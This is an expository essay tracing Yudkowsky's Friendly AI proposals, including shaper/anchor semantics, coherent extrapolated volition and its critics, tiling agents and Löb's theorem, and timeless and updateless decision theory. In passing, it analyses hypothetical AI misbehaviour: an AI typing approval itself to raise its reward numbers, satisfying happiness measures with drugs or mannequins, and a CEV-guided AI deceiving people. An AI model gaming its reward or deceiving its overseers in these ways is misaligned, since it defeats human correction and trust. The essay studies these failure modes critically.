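Yudkowsky did not propose simply ordering the AI to keep its programmers happy, because it could do that by rewiring their brains. The loss of the Midwest is an example of a problem Wiener had raised earlier, that a machine may act too fast for anyone to interfere.

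### Learning the reasons behind the rules

Programmers cannot foresee every case, and some of what they tell an AI will be wrong. Yudkowsky therefore planned to teach the AI the reasons behind their moral judgements. He called these reasons *shapers* and the plan *shaper/anchor semantics*.

He imagined a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get thousands of vehicles to their destinations at 40 miles an hour. A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they reach vehicle 4,145. If the AI treats every instruction as an isolated fact, it has no basis for deciding what to do with this vehicle. If it considers that the instructions may have a common cause, it will guess that this vehicle should also travel at 40 miles an hour. Even a 1% chance that the guess is right is enough reason to move the vehicle, provided that there is no reason against it.

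Shapers would also let an AI correct moral mistakes. Suppose someone wants requests from people whose surnames begin with P to count half as much, because they believe these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. This view combines a widely shared principle, that exceptional treatment requires an exceptional reason, with a presumably false claim about mime. The AI would keep the principle, correct the claim, and conclude that these people deserve equal treatment.

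An *anchor* is a judgement whose reasons the AI does not fully know and the programmers sometimes cannot fully explain. If the programmers forbid something and the AI finds that their stated reason is wrong, it keeps the ban for the time being, because there may be a good reason nobody has put into words. It looks for that reason by asking questions or studying how people think. Yudkowsky warned that an AI might misuse an anchor by accepting any argument that led to the desired conclusion.

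The method of representing goals might also be wrong, and *causal validity semantics* was supposed to deal with this. The AI sees its whole design as the result of a chain of causes that runs from the programmers' reasons and intentions to its code, and it treats anything that enters the chain by accident as an error. Just as a typist who means to write "friendly" but types "frqendly" corrects the *q*, the AI should undo a bug, a stray change in its memory, or a design that does not do what its designers intended. The programmers could even tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly.

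This plan relies on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. If the AI follows the causes back far enough, it reaches lifeless chemicals, which have no intentions, so the rule seems to make everything invalid. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on this. He tentatively answered that the AI should use its values as a whole to judge each part, as people do when they revise their own philosophies. This could expose one bad value among many good ones, but if most of the values were bad, the AI might use them to justify each other.

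Yudkowsky did not want the AI's final values to depend on who programmed it. He divided human minds into features that almost everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. He wanted the final values to rest on the shared features and the abilities, but not on the programmers' personal beliefs. He expected selfish wishes to largely cancel out across humanity, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce each other.

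### What does "Friendliness" refer to?

Yudkowsky identified an easy way to get the design wrong. Suppose engineers give an AI several goals with a number attached to each, and the numbers rise or fall when a programmer types approval or disapproval. Yudkowsky wrote that calling such a number a probability "doesn't make it one", because the same program would work just as well for an AI that cares about some goals more than others. In that case the AI's real goal may be whatever changes the numbers, and it could do best by typing the approval itself.

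The AI must therefore treat approval as evidence of something else, and the theory needs an account of what that is. The Bayesian example starts with 90,000 worlds in which X is Friendly, but that number is meaningless unless something determines which worlds those are.

Bill Hibbard (2003) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without setting rigorous standards for them. He thought that basing Friendliness on what humans share did not help, since only a superintelligence could know people well enough to work out what they share. Until the AI reached that level, it would learn from whatever values its programmers chose. Yudkowsky later criticised Hibbard's own plan, which was to train machines to value human happiness.

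Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded much of this. He called his text "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory, which he did not have, would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that it knows how to perform. He added that a young AI should not be acting in the world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said.

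In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard proposed controlling an AI's values but not its reasoning, except to ensure its accuracy. The values would start with simple measures of human happiness and grow richer through learning, as a baby's love for its mother starts with warmth and milk. Later that month, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy such measures with a euphoria drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins, an early version of his example of microscopic smiling faces.

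In a reply to Yudkowsky on 30 May 2003, Hibbard wrote that an intelligent machine would understand that happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice delighted him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. Hibbard cares about his wife, and the sound is only a sign that she is happy, so he does not want the recording. An AI that valued the sound itself would have no reason to prefer her to the tape.

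However, Hibbard was right that the objection applies to any values that designers define by something measurable. An AI can satisfy a measure without doing what its designers want, but they can only program goals that are connected to something it can detect. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky had a solution to this problem.

They also disagreed about who would build dangerous AI. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, whose owners would give them goals such as profit or military victory. He thought only democratic regulation could prevent this. Yudkowsky thought anyone with such a shallow goal would lack the understanding to control a superintelligence, so people fighting over its values were only fighting over who would destroy the world. He thought those who did understand the problem would see how to choose values fairly.

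Hibbard predicted the owners of AI well, since large companies now run the leading systems on extremely expensive computers. Yudkowsky's reply works only if control is all or nothing. Companies have partial control over their current models, and to that extent it matters whose values they choose. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard acknowledged that Yudkowsky's next theory no longer relied on the undefined words, but complained that it still neglected politics.

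### No code, and a text its author disowned

When *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, the Singularity Institute had not started coding. Yudkowsky thought that external reference semantics would be fairly simple to add to any existing AI that stored its goals explicitly, but he had no working system to test this on. Commenters were still complaining in 2008, when Yudkowsky described how he had given up his early plans. One jokingly demanded to see the code, and another wanted at least a formal definition of "Friendly".

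In the same discussion Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the first powerful AI to arrive before they had finished. Yudkowsky answered that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", so building an AI and making it Friendly could not be separate problems. Legg's warning has proved sound, since programmers cannot attach probabilities to a language model's goals when it has no explicit list of them.

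In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his account of what Friendliness is, and he later declared the whole text obsolete. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor reported that several people at the institute thought it made important points found nowhere else, although another felt that it lacked mathematical rigour. Yudkowsky himself thought that either his later writings or a good AI textbook had superseded everything in it, and he named Russell and Norvig's as the textbook. His judgment seems too harsh on external reference semantics, since Russell later gave machines much the same reason to accept correction.

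## Coherent extrapolated volition: what a Friendly AI should aim at

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, an AI would treat its stated goals as guesses about "Friendliness", but he had not said what would make a guess correct. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that the AI should aim at what humanity would agree on wanting if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Programmers would specify how to work out these wants, but not the wants themselves. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that programmers must not give an AI a bag of ideas they happen to like, such as socialism or making people happy. He called this "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he said about Friendly AI.

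### Why a list of values would not do

Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with such lists in essays written between 2007 and 2009. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building. The device does not understand English, so the user sets it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

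Adding more prohibitions would not solve the problem, because the user cares about far more than distance. The user wants her alive, unburned and not terrified, and would accept the family dog's death to save her, but perhaps not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in 2024, he stressed that he meant how much a machine would have to value, not how much it could understand.

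*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why human values have so many parts. Natural selection favours only one thing, leaving descendants, but early animals could not reason about descendants. Instead, they evolved to find rewarding the things that tended to go with leaving descendants, such as sweet food, sex and strong alliances. When humans later became able to plan, they used planning to get those same rewards, which is why people use contraception and eat sweets that do them no good. These desires do not reduce to a single quantity that a programmer could write down.

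Yudkowsky then argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the result. *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has every human value except a dislike of repetition, and so replays one perfect experience forever. Another mind seeks the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, but does not care whether it really does either. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities without which the future would lose most of its value.

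Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, a machine has 100 units of resources to divide among them, and each ingredient yields the square root of what it receives.

- If the total value is the sum, an even split gives 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6. A machine that omits one ingredient still achieves 9 × √(100 ÷ 9) = 30, a loss of 5%.
- If the total value is the product, omitting one ingredient reduces it to zero.

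Leaving consciousness out of a machine's goal would plausibly make everything else worthless, because nobody would be there to enjoy it, whereas leaving out a taste for music probably would not. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one value is essential in this way, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with simplicity of value* suggested that a simple goal might still capture a worthwhile part of what matters. But nobody knows which omissions would be harmless, and a machine that lacked a dislike of cruelty could produce something worse than nothing. This is a good reason to distrust a list of values, even if most omissions would not be catastrophic.

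### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has not really helped him.

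To find someone's volition, an AI would model the person's mind, change the model, and see what the changed person would choose. The definition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) lists four such changes.

- *Knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
- *Thought faster.* This includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
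- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. His volition therefore excludes the killing.
- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI also models how people would influence one another, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would develop differently.

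The third change is the most debatable, since Fred's hatred is as much a part of him as his belief about it. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should first ask which of his desires Fred would want it to count. This works if Fred is ashamed of his hatred, but if he were proud of it, he would keep it.

The AI would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive and act only where the results agree. The extrapolated people could also change or replace the procedure.

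### Why "no" counts for more than "yes"

Extrapolation can go wrong, so Yudkowsky defined three measures of how much to trust it. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You would refuse a banana if you had one, and complain if you didn't |
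| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now | You would agree at once, or only after years of education, or never understand it |

Yudkowsky thought that people helping one another should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept their decision, because humans predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's "own good". He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. It could extrapolate further, but should treat what it found cautiously.

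Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering towards a narrow outcome rules out far more futures than preventing one does. Greater spread, muddle or distance should therefore weaken the case for pursuing an outcome faster than the case for preventing one.

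The same caution means CEV is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but one can illustrate the idea by multiplying each group's share of the population by the strength of its preference, from 0 to 10, and its clarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose the proposal is to remove grief from human life, and the remaining 30% do not care.

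- The majority mildly favours it, but many would regret the change: 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60
- The minority firmly opposes it: 10 × 9 × 1 = 90

The AI leaves grief alone. If the sides were reversed, so that the minority wanted to remove grief and the muddled majority objected, support would be 90 against 60. But the AI would still do nothing if it needed support of three times the opposition before acting.

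This protects minorities, but it also lets them block good changes. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem, which was that if every change required a compromise, people might never get far from the programmers' first attempt. He therefore made these rules optional features of a world that people might choose to live in, and allowed them into the starting design only if they did not make that design hard to change. CEV's main purpose was now to find out from humanity what should replace it.

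### What Yudkowsky left unsolved

Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for a Friendly AI was harder, in theory, than keeping the goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, but easier than specifying any goal at all in a way that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. He worried that people would neglect the last problem because arguing about ideal futures is more fun. On his mailing list, anyone who wanted to speculate about what CEV would choose had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours of argument, or $1,000 for a permanent pass.

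*Alignment*, a forum post from July 2024, proposes telling a language model to do what the user would have wanted. A commenter replied that this reinvents coherent extrapolated volition for one person, and distinguished choosing such a goal from the technical problem of getting a machine to pursue it.

Extrapolation might also be impossible or morally wrong. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious, and avoiding such models might systematically bias the AI's predictions of people's wishes. Yudkowsky hoped that statistical estimates would be enough, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on something. If people's wishes were too chaotic even for that, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

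Yudkowsky later decided that CEV was far too difficult for a first attempt. His article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, recommends first building an AI that carries out limited tasks. It proposes CEV as a goal that people could agree on in advance for a second AI.

### Would people's wishes agree?

A common concern is that nobody can faithfully turn human values into anything coherent. Häggström raised this concern in his review of Bostrom's book, and *Superintelligence 23*, a reading group's notes on the chapter about CEV, uses his review to introduce it.

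Yudkowsky gave two reasons to hope that people's extrapolated wishes would cohere. First, many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would remove. Second, he had argued in 2001 that selfish wishes cancel out and altruistic ones add up, and he now made the same argument about hatred and love. However, people who agree on all the facts can still value different things, and the second reason assumes that extrapolated people would become kinder. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and that the project should then fail.

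Yudkowsky's better reply is that CEV does not need complete agreement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong reference page with the same title as his essay, quotes him as saying that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" and keep other options open. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a paperclip maximiser from killing them, but not to decide which toppings go on pizza. Requiring only partial agreement makes CEV more plausible but less informative, because agreement that people should survive does not determine what an AI should do with the rest of the galaxy.

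Recent critics more broadly reject the idea of a single ideal. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV treats disagreement as a mistake about something "true and deep" waiting to be discovered. It recognises that careful versions of CEV admit great uncertainty about the answer, but says they still put the ideal ahead of what people actually want. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. This only partly answers the criticism, because the machine would act on its result whether or not people accepted it.

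### Whose wishes count?

Programmers also have to decide whose volition to extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose everyone alive, with equal weight, and defended this with a story about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they look for advice that would help anyone escape deep errors, and decide on extrapolating the volition of all humanity. Yudkowsky resolved to follow the advice he would give the al-Qaeda programmers.

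*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says the two sides in the story discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, and objects that each culture has its own morality. But in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on a method, and the terrorists still expect it to lead everyone to Islam, so the agreement may not last once the AI announces the answer.

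Giving living people equal weight is also debatable. Animals, the dead and future generations would count only if living people's extrapolated wishes included them. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that the living are the ones who can object to the project. A commenter there pointed out that this reasoning favours the powerful, since equal weighting would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. In a later draft, *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom questions the focus on humans altogether. He suggests that norms may exist based on the preferences of much more powerful beings elsewhere, and that insisting on human norms at all costs may be arrogant.

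Counting everyone creates a further danger, which Yudkowsky called "a real possibility". If 80% of extrapolated people were selfish, they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. One questioner wanted inalienable rights to rule this out. Yudkowsky refused, because programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the AI would be taking over the world, and if he wrote ten he "would get at least three Wrong". He also rejected carrying out each person's volition separately, because a collective procedure could later choose to work that way, but an individual one could never switch back.

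On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI first work out everyone's CEV and then predict whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, approve it. If they would not, the AI would repeat the calculation without the parts of people's minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI would shut down. This deals with the selfish majority by giving the builders a veto and applying their test of who deserves a say. In 2004 he had described programmers choosing whose wisdom to follow as "taking over the world by proxy".

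A selfish minority could be just as dangerous. Bostrom had proposed settling conflicts between moral theories through negotiation in an imaginary parliament, and Arbital's page uses this as a model for CEV. If negotiations fail, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what follows if 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and hell −100. For everyone else, failure is then worth:

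0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for not creating hell, an outcome worth 0. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends the concern to other AIs built to do what a group wants. It warns that starting with an AI that follows instructions would not prevent someone from building one of these later.

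### What if people hated the result?

Yudkowsky thought that even a good future would horrify people today. Americans in 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been pleased that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had been able to veto that future, they might have prevented moral progress. But without any check on the AI, a programming mistake could destroy everyone.

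Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off, but they could not keep adjusting it until they liked the result. He would allow them about three attempts, which would give them some influence over the future, but far less than if they wrote the goal themselves.

This compromise depends on the judge telling a strange but good future from a bad one, which is harder the further the extrapolation goes. The extrapolated selves might judge badly too. A commenter on Arbital recalled the philosopher David Sobel's objection to theories that define a person's good as what an ideal version of that person would advise. Sobel objected that the ideal self might find ordinary life so inferior that it recommended death. The commenter suggested giving the ideal self only knowledge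 and skills that the real person could acquire. That would keep the ideal self closer to the real person, but would also limit how much moral progress CEV could discover.

### Indirect normativity and recent alternatives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom placed CEV in a broader family that he called *indirect normativity*. Pablo's reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) contrasts it with direct specification, for which Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are the standard example. Häggström (2014) discusses another version of indirect normativity, which is to have the superintelligence do what is morally right and rely on it to find out what that is. This avoids the question of whose wishes count, but it works only if there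 is a moral truth to find, and people might not like what that truth required of them.

CEV is still a standard reference point. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it among its key safety terms. But recent proposals tend to depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but aims to support human flourishing while people build and use AI, with many groups pursuing different goals that it doesn't assume will converge.

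*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It keeps the idealised target but also requires the AI to be accurate, honest and competent and to follow predictable rules. Almost any set of goals depends on these requirements, and developers can test accuracy and competence today without solving extrapolation. The paper points out that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, whereas an AI under the paper's scheme would stay honest.

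Yudkowsky's objection to lists has less force against a floor of this kind, because people decide everything above it. An omission therefore matters less than it would in a complete statement of what an AI should achieve. A mistaken rule could still do lasting harm if nobody could change it, which is why he wanted CEV to be able to rewrite itself.

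## Self-modifying machines that keep their goals

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be able to rewrite itself, but an AI that can change its own goal on purpose could also damage it by accident. His first technical requirement for a Friendly AI, in 2004, was therefore that something stay constant through every change the machine makes to its own code. This could be a rule for correcting the goal instead of a fixed list of aims. He thought the problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) he and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to solving it, which they could only partly remove.

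### Why Yudkowsky wanted proof

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a clever machine would edit out any constraint. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he drafted in 2006, he replied that a machine able to change its goals would not necessarily have a motive to do so.

An AI could still change its goal by mistake. Suppose it redesigns its memory to run faster and the change slightly distorts its goal. The new version will judge later changes by the distorted goal, so it will protect the error.

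Even rare mistakes become likely over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent chance ε of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives *n* rewrites is:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, an illustrative figure, the goal would have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. With a 1% error rate, its chance would be about one in 23,000. For a 99.9% chance of survival, the error rate would have to be one in a million, and engineers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it was that low.

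Yudkowsky took the design of computer chips as a model for doing better. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, a program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every line. A formal proof with ten billion steps is then as reliable as one with ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine a person's skill at finding proofs with a machine's reliability at checking them. He cited a related idea from 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

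Proof would not make the AI perfectly safe, since the axioms or the assumptions about the hardware might be false. But all the rewrites would share those errors, so the risk would not grow with each rewrite. If there is a 2% chance that the assumptions are wrong, and the proofs are otherwise sound, the goal has a 98% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, compared with 37% if each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of losing it.

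A proof of this kind preserves a bad goal as faithfully as a good one. One of the ways to wipe out humanity that Yudkowsky listed in 2004 was to build an AI that improves itself with near-certainty, but to misunderstand what its goal will make it do.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

The plan runs into trouble when an AI has to approve a successor that also relies on proofs. Let *T* be a consistent system of axioms and rules that can express arithmetic, and let □P mean "*T* has a proof of P". One might expect *T* to prove □P → P for every statement P, which says that if *T* proves P, then P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot:

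If *T* proves (□P → P), then *T* proves P.

So *T* can prove that any proof of P in *T* would be correct only when it can prove P itself. For example, if *T* proved that any proof of "0 = 1" in *T* would be correct, it would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

Suppose an AI reasons in *T* and wants to build a more capable successor that also reasons in *T*. The formula *b* → *G* means "if the successor takes action *b*, the result serves goal *G*".

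1. The successor takes an action *b* only after finding a proof in *T* that b → G. The first AI can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor takes *b*, then □(b → G) is true.
3. To approve the successor, the first AI must get from "there is a proof that *b* serves the goal" to "*b* serves the goal". It needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. It needs this for every action the successor might consider, including ones that nobody has examined.
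5. By Löb's theorem, *T* cannot prove the implication for any action where it cannot prove b → G itself. The first AI therefore has no general proof that the successor is trustworthy.

An agent could still check its successor's actions one at a time, but then it would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. They named this requirement the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge.

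One way around the obstacle is to give the first AI a stronger system, made of *T* and an extra axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. The AI can then trust a successor that uses *T* alone. However, that successor can trust only an AI with a still weaker system. Each rewrite therefore removes one axiom of this kind, and an AI that starts with a thousand of them can rewrite itself a thousand times.

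Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the word "tiling" for agents that approve successors much like themselves, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They found technical ways to avoid the loss of trust, but their extension of the work to uncertain environments was crude.

The obstacle would lead an AI that insisted on proof to refuse useful rewrites. It does not prove that a self-improving AI must lose its goal, but that becomes a danger if the designers relax the proof requirement without an equally reliable replacement.

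### Newcomb's problem

An AI might preserve its goal and still have reason to replace its method of choosing actions. Yudkowsky's biography on the website Edge describes his aim as a "reflective decision theory" for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code. The dominant theory of rational choice fell short of this because an agent using it would have reason to replace it if it expected to face Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Yudkowsky discussed in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008).

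Omega, a superintelligence, offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The player can take both boxes or only box B. Omega has already put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Suppose Omega's predictions are 99% accurate.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
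- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

*Causal decision theory*, which Yudkowsky described as the dominant view, nevertheless recommends taking both boxes. It evaluates an action only by its effects, and the player's choice can't change what is already in box B. Whether box B is full or empty, taking both yields $1,000 more.

But suppose an AI following this theory learns about the game before Omega makes its prediction. Rewriting itself to take one box will cause Omega to fill box B, so the AI expects $990,000 if it makes the change and $11,000 if it doesn't. By its own theory, it should stop following the theory, and its designers would then have to work out the properties of whatever replaced it.

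Philosophers who defend taking both boxes accept that a player who can make a binding commitment in advance should do so, but they deny that this makes one-boxing rational afterwards. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, imagines a player, Rachel, who takes the $1,000 and admits that she wishes she were the type of person for whom Omega fills the box. She says that since she isn't, refusing the $1,000 would only make her poorer. Yudkowsky answered that a rational agent should never envy someone else merely for their choice, since it could have made the same choice. For someone designing a machine, the agreement about advance commitment matters more than this dispute, because a machine that can edit its own code can easily commit itself.

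### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky had an alternative, *timeless decision theory*, but said he wrote too slowly to publish it. He finally summarized it in August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation takes place.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both calculating 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other shows before light could travel between them. Neither calculator affects the other, and an observer might already know the exact starting state of both. The displays match because both depend on the same fact of arithmetic. He added such facts to the diagrams researchers use to represent cause and effect.

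If Omega predicts the player's choice by running the same reasoning as the player, Omega and the player are like the two calculators. A player who decides to take one box should expect that Omega's copy of the reasoning reached the same result and that box B is full.

*Evidential decision theory* also recommends one box, because that choice is good evidence that the money is there. But it goes wrong in a case where a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Since smokers more often have the gene, the theory advises against smoking, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer. A timeless agent would smoke, because its decision doesn't affect its genes.

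Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a different change that month in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His *updateless decision theory* is easiest to see in a problem that *Timeline of decision theory* traces to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, but before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth:

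0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An updateless agent pays, because it judges each response by the probabilities it held before it saw anything, and so does what it would have wanted to commit to. It can still learn from experience. Dai worked through a game of guessing the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white. The best plan in that game gives the same predictions as ordinary updating. After one red ball, for instance, the chance that the next is red is 4 in 9.

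*Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, says this matters for safety because an AI that disagrees with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. But Dai's design relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow estimate the consequences of a choice, including what other programs would do. He called handling such mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

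Dai's first version also failed to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from pressing red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 from pressing green, so it may settle for red twice. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose a complete policy at once, which gives green both times.

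Timeless agents were not fully stable either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's summary imagined a game in which two programs each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both cooperate, each gets 5, but a program that defects against a cooperator gets 6. The player submits a program to play against timeless programs, each of which has an even chance of meeting the submitted program or another timeless one. If the player submits a causal program, the timeless programs still cooperate, because they expect to meet one another half the time. The causal program defects and gets 6, where a timeless program would have got 5. A timeless agent that could modify itself would therefore become a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed stability only for problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decision and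 not on how it reaches it. That restriction is a serious limit, since powerful AIs might well inspect one another's code.

Such inspection can also help programs cooperate, as Löb's theorem shows. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". One can prove from their code that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both cooperate. Later work extended this result to programs with limited memory and time.

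*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, presented a successor to timeless decision theory to academic philosophers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that taking both boxes is plainly rational in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent. The player can see the money, and taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though one-boxers usually leave with more. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of rationality, but it has less force against the theory as a forecast of what a self-modifying AI would turn itself into.

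### Proofs and trained networks

Critics doubted that anyone would build a real AI this way, and so far they have been right. A language model has no explicit goal for a proof to refer to, and nobody knows how to state "the goal stays the same" as a theorem about its trained weights.

Some commenters on LessWrong also challenged the arithmetic behind the demand for proof. If the risk falls with each rewrite, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 1.2% no matter how many rewrites follow. Defenders of the research replied that an AI would still need some way to become that confident, and that they knew of no way except formal proof to do so for most changes to a complex program.

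Another possibility is to design the AI so that errors shrink. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) applies the contraction mapping theorem, which concerns processes that bring any two starting points closer together each time they run. Suppose that an AI should give safety a weight of 0.8, and that each rewrite halves any error in the weight but adds a new one of up to 0.01. If the weight starts out correct, the error never exceeds 0.02, even after a billion rewrites. In this example, though, the AI must still know which way to correct itself after its goal has changed, which is much of the original problem. The paper only sketches its proofs.

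MIRI's researchers argued in 2014 that someone who cannot say what the best decision would be, even with unlimited computing power, is probably not ready to design a practical method for approximating it. They did not claim that engineers would run their idealised agents. MIRI later called this kind of work "deconfusion". The argument is a reasonable defence of the research on decision theory, which showed that an agent following a widely accepted rule would choose to replace that rule. It is a weaker defence of the whole programme, because clearer concepts did not lead to a method that engineers could apply to the systems they were building.

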